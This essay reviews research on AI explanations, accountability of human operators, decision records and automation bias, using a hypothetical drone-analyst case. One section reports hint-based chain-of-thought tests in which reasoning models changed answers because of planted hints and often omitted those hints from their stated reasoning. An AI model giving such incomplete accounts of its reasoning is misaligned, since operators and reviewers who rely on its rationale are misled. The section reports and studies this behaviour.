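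This does not justify relying on every score. A system that predicts loan defaults from age and postcode may do better than chance, but an applicant's postcode is the same whether or not he will repay. Scholars also disagree about whether evidence about a person can be distinguished from evidence about his group. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers counterexamples to two leading attempts to distinguish them, one based on causal links and the other on whether the evidence is sensitive to the truth.

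A safer reply is that the doctor says only that treatment was sensible at those odds, whereas a court that convicts a man declares that he did something and condemns him for it. The case of the grey van falls somewhere in between. If two flags in seven are right, that could justify a closer look at the van, but an analyst who reported the driver as a smuggler on that basis alone would be making the mistake that the court must avoid.

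### When conditions change

The results of drug trials often carry over to other hospitals better than the results of AI tests do. Blackman and Veerapen quote an example of a model for diabetic eye disease that had surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade. They reply that such failures concern the quality of the algorithm and its data, which transparent development would reveal. They add that an explainable system can fail in the same way. But development documents may not mention the lighting in a particular clinic, so the operator also needs monitoring data from her own workplace.

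Those data may come too slowly. In the specimen, the ward has 28 warnings a quarter. If the share of correct warnings fell from four in seven to three in seven, the expected number of correct warnings would drop from 16 to 12. But even if the system had not changed, chance would produce 12 or fewer in about one of every ten quarters. The ward might need several quarters of data to be confident that something was wrong.

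The view is hardest to defend when a system predicts correctly only until people act on its predictions. A pneumonia model discussed in the review rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. London replies that the model is biased only if it is meant to estimate risk apart from current medical practice, and that all patients' outcomes reflect the treatment they received. That is correct, but a hospital that used the low scores to keep asthmatics out of intensive care would take away the treatment that had made the scores accurate. Tests on past patients would not reveal this danger, though a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the score might well suspect it. Monitoring would eventually reveal it, but only after patients had died.

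### Reasons instead of odds

Some writers in the review hold that respecting patients as autonomous agents requires a dialogue aimed at mutual understanding, and that a person given an upsetting diagnosis gains some dignity from knowing how the doctor reached it. This is close to Bjerring and Busch's worry about Mary. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors have to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, not how the algorithm works. If a system offers only one treatment, the patient loses her choice because of that design, not because the system is opaque. They propose that the system rank several suitable treatments and that either it or the doctor explain the risks and side effects. Blackman and Veerapen add that, by some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients have a symptom that their doctors never explain in biomedical terms, so medicine often proceeds without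 the understanding critics demand of AI.

These replies work best when the person who bears the risk also stands to gain and can refuse. Someone who takes aspirin accepts a small chance of harm for her own benefit, and a good trial may be all the justification she needs. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* requires a medical justification to appeal to values that the patient endorses. The driver of the grey van endorsed nothing and had nothing to gain from the stop. If he had survived, the analyst could have told him how often the system's flags are right. He could fairly have answered that this might be a reason for her unit to use the system, but that it didn't tell him what he had done to be flagged.

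## The case for records and review over explanations

Suppose the driver had survived, and the analyst had told him that the men and the cylinders raised his van's score. He would have a reason but no way to check it. He also wouldn't know whether she watched the clip before signing, or whether anyone would have listened if she had refused. People who prefer records and review to explanations care most about these last two points. They argue that a plausible explanation, which may be false, makes an operator look accountable whether or not she used any judgement. Her audience would learn more from a record made at the time, provided that someone independent examines it and can correct the decision. The operator must also have had the power to refuse, because otherwise she is answering for a choice she didn't have.

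In the opinion piece *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) calls human review "procedural theater" when the reviewer is present but relies on the system so much that they can't catch its mistakes. He asks whether explanations in government offices help officials judge or are mainly a compliance ritual.

### Where the blame goes

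*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* argues that explanations can misdirect blame. It deals with systems that make consequential decisions, at least in practice, and explain them afterwards. On one philosophical account, blaming someone means responding to the reasons they acted on. A system that gives reasons may therefore seem an appropriate target for blame, and more capable and intentional than a system that gives none. But software cannot suffer a penalty, and blaming it draws attention away from the developers, who usually have the most money to compensate victims.

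Explanations can also make it seem that the person affected had control. A borrower who is told she lacked collateral seems to have learned what to change, but she may have no way to get any. Developers choose what the explanations contain, so they can emphasise the software's part or the borrower's and leave out their own. The paper recommends records of the whole process, binding regulation, and a preference for interpretable models, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also favours over post-hoc explanations. It discusses operators in only one paragraph. Operators have power over the people they decide about but depend on the developers, and they may absorb the developers' responsibility because they are closest to the harm.

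Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, who wrote the paper with a fourth researcher, later tested how explanations affect blame, and their results give the paper's argument little support. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, 209 people read about a firm whose AI system had rejected a job applicant called Taylor. The system either gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it had rejected her because she was a woman. Citing her lack of experience had no detectable effect on how much participants blamed the system, its developer or the firm. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the firm, but not for the system. So an explanation that exposed a bad reason directed blame towards people, as supporters of explanations hope. However, the "user" in this study was a whole company, with no individual between the system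 and Taylor, so the study doesn't show what happens to an analyst who signs her own name. Lima and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which users were blamed less when machines explained their own mistakes.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) makes the best-known argument concerning the individual operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level and the reading the operators used instead was misleading. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors and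 the autopilot suddenly handed control to the pilots. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on other planes.

Neither case involved an AI explanation, but one could have made matters worse. Once a heatmap has appeared on the analyst's screen, the developer can say the analyst had all the information she needed. Baum and colleagues want explanations partly because they make a person like Herbert a fitting target for blame. But if he has no time to read the explanation or no authority to refuse the recommendation, the explanation only makes him easier to blame.

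In Elish's one counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s, and blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, months of inquiry had already traced the fault. This suggests that early investigation protects operators, but it may not be enough. Investigators recovered Flight 447's flight recorders and listed several causes, but the news still led with the pilots.

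A record can even create a crumple zone. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, television stations were repeating footage of the safety driver looking down. Two months later, a preliminary official report described how the software had misclassified the pedestrian and how Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, a decision made by people the camera had not filmed.

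### One output, several explanations

Even an operator with time to read an explanation needs it to be true, and preferably to answer the question that her audience will ask. Suppose that the system scores vans by a simple rule, where *m* is the number of men in view and *c* the number of cylinders:

score = 2*m* + *c*

The grey van has two men and seven cylinders, so it scores 11. Which feature mattered more?

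- One more man would add 2 to the score and one more cylinder would add 1, so the score is more sensitive to the men.
- Compared with an empty van and nobody near it, the men contributed 4 points and the cylinders 7, so the cylinders mattered more.
- Compared with an ordinary gas delivery, with one man and seven cylinders, the second man contributed 2 points and the cylinders nothing.

All three answers are true of the same rule. If the analyst tells the family that the cylinders caused the flag, she is right when the comparison is with an empty van. But if they want to know why the system didn't classify the van as a gas delivery, the second man is the reason.

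Attribution methods for real systems differ in similar ways, and nobody can check those systems by hand. Some methods measure sensitivity, while others compare the input with a baseline such as the empty van. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) points out that a relevant feature can look irrelevant under another baseline, as the cylinders do here.

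Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much explanation methods disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, two methods that score whole regions ranked them almost identically (a correlation of 0.90), while two that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86 percent of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary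 rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these methods compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. Disagreement is evidence of a fault only if the methods share a baseline and several other settings. This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an operator whose screen shows one heatmap and no baseline. She cannot tell which quantity it shows, and whoever chose the method may have picked the one with the most flattering results. Agreement between methods wouldn't prove the heatmap right either, because two methods can make the same mistake.

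### Reasons that a language model states

An operator could easily copy a language model's stated rationale into her report. To test whether such rationales are complete, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

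*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. The study used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed the answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. The rate was 53.9 percent for the professor hint and 35.5 percent for the earlier-conversation hint.

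Users may see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. The models were asked only to select one option, so they might have acknowledged the hint more often if asked for a full justification.

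These percentages also depend heavily on the counting method. With a more lenient one, Young's overall figure rises from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and his figure for the professor hint rises from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in his main analysis, nearly twice its result in 2025, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. So an operator shouldn't quote any of these rates for her own system. But every model left out some of the hints that changed its answers.

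Researchers disagree about whether an omission makes the stated reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested three fairly small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up as the model reasons, mostly without being mentioned. In that case, the stated steps might all have contributed to the answer, but the text would still omit the hint's decisive influence.

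This matters when an operator passes a rationale on. Suppose the analyst asks a language model to assess the clip and mentions that her commander suspects the van. The model labels the van suspicious and lists the cylinders and the tarpaulin as reasons. If she forwards those reasons, the commander may mistake his own suspicion for independent confirmation. The danger would be greatest if the text were used to justify a strike.

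She can still use the rationale as a list of things to check, and give what she confirms in the footage as her own reasons. But she can't vouch that those reasons produced the system's output. In an honest report, she would list the system's reasons and note which she confirmed and which she could not check. She should also include her request, so that a reviewer can rerun it without the remark about the commander.

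### What the record should hold

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose keeping records of the whole decision process, from the decision to buy or build a system to any later investigation. They argue that explanations of a model cover too little, because problems often begin elsewhere, for instance in a bad choice of purpose or a false assumption about how people will use the system. For the operator's part in the process, a record of the grey van decision would need at least these entries:

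| Entry | For the grey van | What a reviewer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The clip, the location and any text that people typed into the system | Whether the output changes when one input is missing |
| Model version | The software, its settings and the threshold for a flag that day | Whether a new run tests the same system |
| Output | The score, the label and any stated rationale, unedited | What the system recommended before anyone reworded it |
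| What the operator saw | A copy of her screen, with any heatmap, error rate or warning | Whether she had the information that others say she had |
| Time spent | When she opened the clip and when she signed, and how many flags were waiting | Whether she could have checked it properly |
| Changes made | Every edit to the recommendation, and who made it | Where a doubt disappeared on its way to the patrol |
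| Reasons for accepting or refusing | A few sentences that she wrote before anyone knew the outcome | Whether her later account matches |

The fifth entry shows why such a record can be more useful than an explanation. If the clip lasts 90 seconds and the analyst signed after 20, no explanation can show that she watched it all. But if her unit expected her to clear 60 flags an hour, the record also shows that her superiors had made a proper check impossible. If the record left out the size of the queue, it would only be evidence against her.

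*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes a useful test of whether a record is good enough. Someone who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may be relied on for, work through it again (or see why that is impossible), and challenge it. So the record must also state the rule the analyst applied, her authority to apply it, the limits of her conclusion and how to contest it. The limits are easy to neglect. "Probably carrying munitions" may be good enough for a stop, but a soldier could take it to mean that the driver is armed. Adding a line to say that the flag was grounds for a search and not evidence about the driver might have helped more at that roadside than any heatmap.

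Brandes also wants decision-makers to write the record when they make the decision, because readers can't tell whether a later record is accurate or a rationalisation. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead readers about where a problem lies, but that indiscriminate recording threatens privacy and can make important information hard to find.

### Who reviews it, and with what power

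A workable arrangement would have at least two reviewers. Someone outside the analyst's chain of command would regularly check a sample of the recommendations she accepted and refused, with the power to reverse her decisions or suspend the system. After serious harm, an outside investigator would also need access to the developer's records, or the inquiry would examine only the analyst's actions. Brandes cites work showing that a record written only by the party under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing. The system should therefore log what it can automatically, and someone outside the analyst's unit should hold a copy.

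Reviewers can also use records to test whether operators are free to override the system, a right that Spatola says must work in practice. If analysts accept 499 of 500 flags from a system that is right two times in seven, they probably lack the time, confidence or permission to refuse.

### Whether the recommendation was sound

Keeping records can become as empty a formality as giving explanations. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic check of their format. The check caught every version that lacked a required entry and none of the others, and it accepted a record whose main entries were blank. More thorough checks would still pass a false record if it was complete and consistent. He cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

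The more serious objection is that even a complete and honest record doesn't show whether the recommendation was sound. It might show that the analyst watched the clip twice, noted her doubts and signed within the rules, but the system could still have flagged the van because of the district it was parked in. A reviewer has to experiment on the saved inputs or use an explanation method to find that out, so review doesn't remove the need for explanations. But it does let someone with more time do the checking and compare several methods and baselines.

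Reviewers could also use many records to work out how often the flags were right, but the unit learns what was in the vans it stopped and seldom what was in those it let pass, so it may never know whether a refusal was correct. Review of a single case usually comes after the harm. An investigator who took a month to discover that the district had raised the score could clear the analyst or correct the system, but the analyst would still have signed knowing only what was on her screen.

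## How answering to others changes operators' judgment and their demand for explanations

An analyst who expects someone to read the record if harm occurs may work differently from the start. She may watch the clip more carefully, which would give her reasons of her own to offer. She may instead defend whatever she has already signed and use the system's explanation only to support it. Or she may avoid opening the explanation in case it contains something she would have to act on. Experiments have found all three reactions, though seldom in people with as much to lose as she has.

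### Agreeing, anticipating and defending

The psychologist Philip Tetlock explains these reactions by assuming that people like to save mental effort. People who know what their audience thinks can save a lot of effort by taking the same position. If they don't know, they try to imagine the audience's objections and consider more sides of the question. Once they have committed themselves to a position, they spend most of their effort on finding reasons why they were right, because they don't want to seem to lack the courage of their convictions.

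Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested how expecting to justify an opinion affects people's thinking. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to justify them in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position and others did so afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity. A participant who simply called the death penalty barbaric scored 1. One who weighed the victims' point of view against the criminals', and supported execution only where guilt was certain, scored 5.

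The results supported all three predictions. They show that accountability can make people think in a more complex way, but not that it makes them right more often, because there is no correct opinion on tuition fees. Tetlock and colleagues cite other experiments in which accountability did reduce errors, for example by making people less overconfident when they predicted someone's behaviour. They also cite one by Fox and Staw in which it made matters worse. Decision-makers who had insecure jobs and answered to a sceptical board were the most likely to put more resources into a failing policy.

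If the theory holds for operators, the timing of an explanation matters as much as its content. An analyst who sees a heatmap before she signs can use it to look for a mistake, but after she has signed, she is more likely to search it for support. The theory also suggests a danger unrelated to explanations. If she knows her commander trusts the system, she can infer from the flag which answer he will accept and satisfy him by agreeing.

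According to a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also care about accuracy, be more interested in how they decided than in the result, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Few operators have such an audience. The analyst's commander is well informed, but the analyst probably knows what he wants to hear. The driver's family have a legitimate reason to ask, but they know little about drone footage and care most about the outcome.

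### Answering for the process or for the outcome

The preference for questions about process needs some defence, because an organisation ultimately wants correct decisions. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss the choice between judging process and judging outcomes for American intelligence analysts. Under a 2007 directive, analysts are judged mainly on their process, for instance whether they describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. One reason is that analysts don't control outcomes, and a correct warning can even look false because someone acted on it in time.

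People can also manipulate outcome measures. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services, which cost the company money. An analyst scored on accuracy could improve her score by choosing easy cases.

But process accountability can turn into a ritual of looking rigorous. It may also punish a dissenter who breaks with the approved method and turns out to be right, whereas judging by outcomes would vindicate that person. Tetlock and Mellers therefore take seriously systems that combine process and outcome accountability. Some financial firms, for example, let traders profit from good results within set risk limits, but may dismiss a trader who exceeds those limits, even if the trader made money.

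Outcome accountability has another weakness, which matters a great deal for anyone working with automatic flags. It can change which errors people make without making them any better at telling the cases apart. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three equally skilled forecasters who demand different amounts of evidence before they call a country a nuclear proliferator. The same can happen to the analyst. Let *M* be the cost to her of passing over a van that does carry munitions, *F* the cost of having an innocent driver stopped, and *p* the probability that the van carries munitions. If she cares only about avoiding blame, she will sign when

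*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad for her, she needs a flag to have a better than one in two chance of being right before she signs it. A flag that is right two times in seven falls short, so she has to find supporting evidence in the clip. If a miss is nine times as bad for her as a false alarm, the threshold falls to one in ten, and she can safely sign every flag without watching the clips. She is accountable for outcomes in both cases. Asking her what she checked would at least make signing without watching harder to defend.

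### Errors with automated aids

Research on accountability and automation began mostly in simulated cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, illustrates the problem that accountability was supposed to solve. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, following a target with a joystick, watching gauges and reporting their position. Half had an automated monitor that signalled when to act. These students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

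Students who relied on the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without a monitor missed 0.18 of the same six. Psychologists call these omission errors. Six other times, the monitor recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. These are commission errors. The students thought the monitor was about 82 percent accurate, when it was actually 94 percent accurate, so blind trust doesn't explain these errors well. Students with the monitor still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

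In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that, in two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit, those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Mosier and colleagues (1998) later separated feeling accountable from having to answer to someone. Telling some professional pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect on errors, but pilots who said they felt accountable made fewer errors, whichever instructions they had received. The feeling may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. An employer who wants fewer errors will find it harder to make operators feel accountable than to tell them they must answer for their performance.

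What people have to answer for also matters. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), as described in *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), found less automation bias among people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Not every kind of accountability helped. This fits the cockpit task, where someone accountable only for steady joystick control would have little reason to look at the gauges. Similarly, a unit that holds its analysts to 60 flags an hour makes them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

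Kupfer and colleagues ran a hiring experiment with 93 participants, 90 percent of them full-time students. Participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five of ten applicants for a job, then did the same for a second job. A dashboard rated each applicant. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

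One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

For the first job, participants who had read about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the group with basic instructions. Those who had read about their responsibility opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the basic group, although they reported feeling more responsible than the other groups.

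Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability for the process improves performance while accountability for the outcome does not. That explanation fits poorly, because the third group expected questions about their reasoning, which is process accountability. A simpler explanation is that the warning about errors gave people a reason to expect that checking would reveal something, while the legal text told them only that checking was their duty. Responsibility may also work, and the experiment may have been too small to show it. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on the number of pages ran from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more, a range that includes the 6.9 pages added by the warning about errors.

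More checking did not lead to better choices either. All three groups picked more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. But the participants who had read about errors rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5), so they would presumably have defended them with more confidence. Across all participants, those who opened more pages tended to choose better, though this could be because diligent people both check more and choose better.

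In a more recent study, *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,200 working managers to review documents. Each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The researchers attributed the documents to an AI tool, to an AI employee called ALEX-3, or to a human employee called Alex. When managers thought of the AI as an employee, they found 18 percent fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The experiment varied the label and not who had to answer for the work, so it can't show that a weaker sense of accountability caused managers to miss errors. But it suggests that an organisation can accidentally weaken that sense by giving its software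 a name and a job title.

### When an algorithm looks easier to defend

An operator who expects questions may also choose the advice that will look best afterwards. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. In half of the conditions, the owner faced an operating decision, whether to sell the house. In the other half, the owner had to report the value on a business loan application, where a loan officer might scrutinise it.

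After a first estimate, participants received advice from an estate agent called Val Jones or from an algorithm called eValEstate. Some also learned that 90 percent of the adviser's estimates came within $5,000 of the sale price. The advice was always 6 percent below the participant's own figure. Participants then gave a final estimate, from which the researchers calculated the weight of the advice:

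weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means that someone ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average weights for the algorithm were as follows:

| Decision | No accuracy rate given | Accuracy rate of 90 percent given |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell (operating) | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| What to report to a lender (reporting) | 0.72 | 0.70 |

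People who had to report the value relied more on the algorithm than people deciding whether to sell, even when they knew nothing about its accuracy. With a first estimate of $300,000 and advice of $282,000, those reporting the value would have ended at about $287,000, and those deciding whether to sell at $290,500. In another experiment, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate. Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that people value algorithms when they want to appear objective.

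Among people who were reporting to a lender, the accuracy rate made no further difference to reliance on the algorithm, but it increased reliance on the estate agent from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this. They think accountable people examine the figure more critically, notice that 90 percent accuracy still leaves errors, and judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same errors.

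This is a problem for anyone who hopes that accountable operators will be guided by tested performance. In this experiment, they relied heavily on the algorithm without evidence of its accuracy and paid little attention to the evidence when they had it. But the result is fragile. Within the algorithm groups, the difference in the effect of the accuracy rate fell just short of statistical significance, even on a lenient one-sided test (*p* = 0.06). The two decisions also differ in more than accountability. Someone applying for a loan may want a high valuation, and accepting a lower figure from an outside source is a good way to look honest. The experiment measured reliance, not accuracy, so relying heavily on the algorithm may have been wise.

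Other audiences may push an operator to rely too little on AI. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) cites evidence that 90 percent of judges do worse than an algorithm when they override it. It proposes that professionals may not decide on accuracy alone because they worry about how their choices look to others. A judge who always agrees with the software might seem to have nothing to contribute. Whether accountability leads to too much or too little reliance may therefore depend on whether the audience admires objectivity or independent judgment. Tetlock's theory would predict this, since in both cases people give the audience what they think it wants.

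### Choosing not to know

The operators discussed so far could not choose what information they received. Real systems often show the score first and put the explanation behind a button. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) studied who chooses to see the explanation. Chan recruited 2,512 people online to act as loan officers for a private American lender (described in Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). Each participant saw pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers, along with the borrowers' income, race, gender and family size. An AI system rated one borrower's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the system and fund only the lower-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans. The loans were real, and a participant's choice could determine who received one.

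Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of 50 cents and let others earn a dollar if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*. About 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

The bonus for repayment made people more likely to look at the score but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The effect was stronger when they knew that the explanation might concern race and gender. To check that they weren't merely avoiding extra reading, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The difference between the two pay groups then almost disappeared.

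Participants had some reason to expect that the explanation would make their decision harder. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to approve both loans. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6 percent increase, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent. So roughly three-quarters of those who learned that the system penalised borrowers for race and gender still followed it.

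Chan's experiment suggests that operators may not want an explanation that could get in the way of their own reward, even when they have access to it. Like Herbert, the personnel manager, they may also hope that not knowing about a bias will excuse them. Many people who argue for explanations instead assume that operators want them and lack only access.

Chan also tested whether other people accept that excuse. His pre-registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes a stage in which participants could pay a cent to take a dollar from someone who had made a selfish decision. That person had either known that the AI took race into account, had no way of knowing, or chosen not to find out. According to Altiorem, participants took an average of 13.3 percent of the earnings of people who had accepted biased recommendations for their own gain, and the penalties were 51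 percent higher for those who had chosen not to know. An operator who doesn't open the explanation may therefore avoid an awkward choice but still be blamed if her audience finds out, for example from a log of what she opened. Nobody in the experiment had to justify a loan to such an audience, so it is uncertain whether expecting to do so would have made them look at the explanation.

People also undervalue explanations for reasons unrelated to conscience. In Chan's second experiment, participants predicted whether a borrower would repay a loan. The AI rated the loan as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason for the rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap on a full-time professional certificate, which does not indicate risk.

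This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the high score, they would now know that the score was misleading. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. Operators are usually in the same position, since they often know something about a case that the system doesn't. A doctor who knows why a reading is high still needs to know whether it raised the score, but she may feel that her own knowledge makes the explanation unnecessary.

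### What stronger accountability might do

These experiments used mild forms of accountability, in which no participant could lose a licence or end up in court over a wrong answer. Kupfer and colleagues told one group to expect questions about their reasoning but never made them justify their decisions. Aghazadeh and colleagues paid participants a dollar for about seven minutes' work, and those reporting to an imaginary lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves than the others did (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale).

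The groups without added accountability are also imperfect comparisons because, as Kupfer and colleagues note, people in experiments expect researchers to evaluate them anyway. This makes added accountability look less effective than it might be at work, where an employee may go months without anyone examining her decisions.

Real accountability may have different effects from the accountability in student experiments, not just larger ones. The threat of dismissal might make an analyst watch every clip twice, or it might make her defend a bad decision more stubbornly, as the insecure decision-makers facing a sceptical board did. Studies of students can't settle this, because students have no career to protect and no history with the people they answer to. They also lack the experience of an operator who has seen a system be right hundreds of times in a row. That experience may tempt her to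 stop checking, but it may also teach her where the system fails.

Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what people do with a recommendation. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), which draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, reports that employees rarely passed an AI output on to customers, managers or colleagues unchanged. A task that only lets people accept or refuse a recommendation can't record such changes.

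Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that vary both accountability and explanation are hard to find. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, varied only their incentives, on the theory that the usual design of AI-assisted work rewards people for relying on the system too much. Chan came closer by varying both pay and access to explanations. But a bonus for repayment rewards a result without requiring anyone to give reasons, and a loan officer with a bonus might behave quite differently if she also had to justify a refusal to the borrower.

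Researchers could test this better by recruiting working professionals and telling half of them, before they saw a case, that an informed reviewer with unknown views would question them about it. Within each half, some would see an explanation before deciding, some only afterwards, and some not at all. The system would make occasional errors that a careful person could find. If Tetlock is right, people who expected questions should catch more of those errors when the explanation came first. When it came afterwards, they should use it mainly to defend what they had already decided.

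## What explanations gain and cost in errors, accuracy and time

Explanations may help a careful operator catch errors, but their drawbacks may outweigh this benefit. A system that provides them may make more errors in the first place, and reading them takes time the operator could have spent on other cases. An organisation may therefore have to choose between an efficient opaque system and a less efficient one that provides explanations.

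### DARPA's curve and Rudin's objection

DARPA's explainable AI program assumed that it is hard to choose between performance and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph of machine-learning methods. In their graph, deep learning performs best but is the least explainable, decision trees perform worst but are the most explainable, and other methods lie in between. The program aimed to make methods more explainable while keeping their performance high. It funded work on modified neural networks, models that are interpretable from the start, and techniques for inferring a simpler approximation of an opaque model by experimenting with it.

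The graph contains no measurements. Gunning and Aha call it notional, as does Turek in his later slides, so it shows what researchers expected but is not evidence that they were right.

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data are well structured and each variable is meaningful. People who can follow a model also notice and fix problems in the data, which can make the final model more accurate. If she is right, a bank that uses an opaque system for loan decisions may have given up a true explanation of them without gaining any accuracy.

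### Tables of data

Rudin's claim is mainly about tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a variable, such as income or age. For these data the graph doesn't even rank the opaque methods correctly. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many small trees, generally outperform deep networks on them. Generalised additive models, which are much easier to follow, remain competitive with neural networks, particularly on small datasets. In its basic form such a model computes

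score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *b* is a constant, and each *f* is a curve the model learned for one variable. A loan officer can see how many points an applicant's income added and how many their existing debts subtracted.

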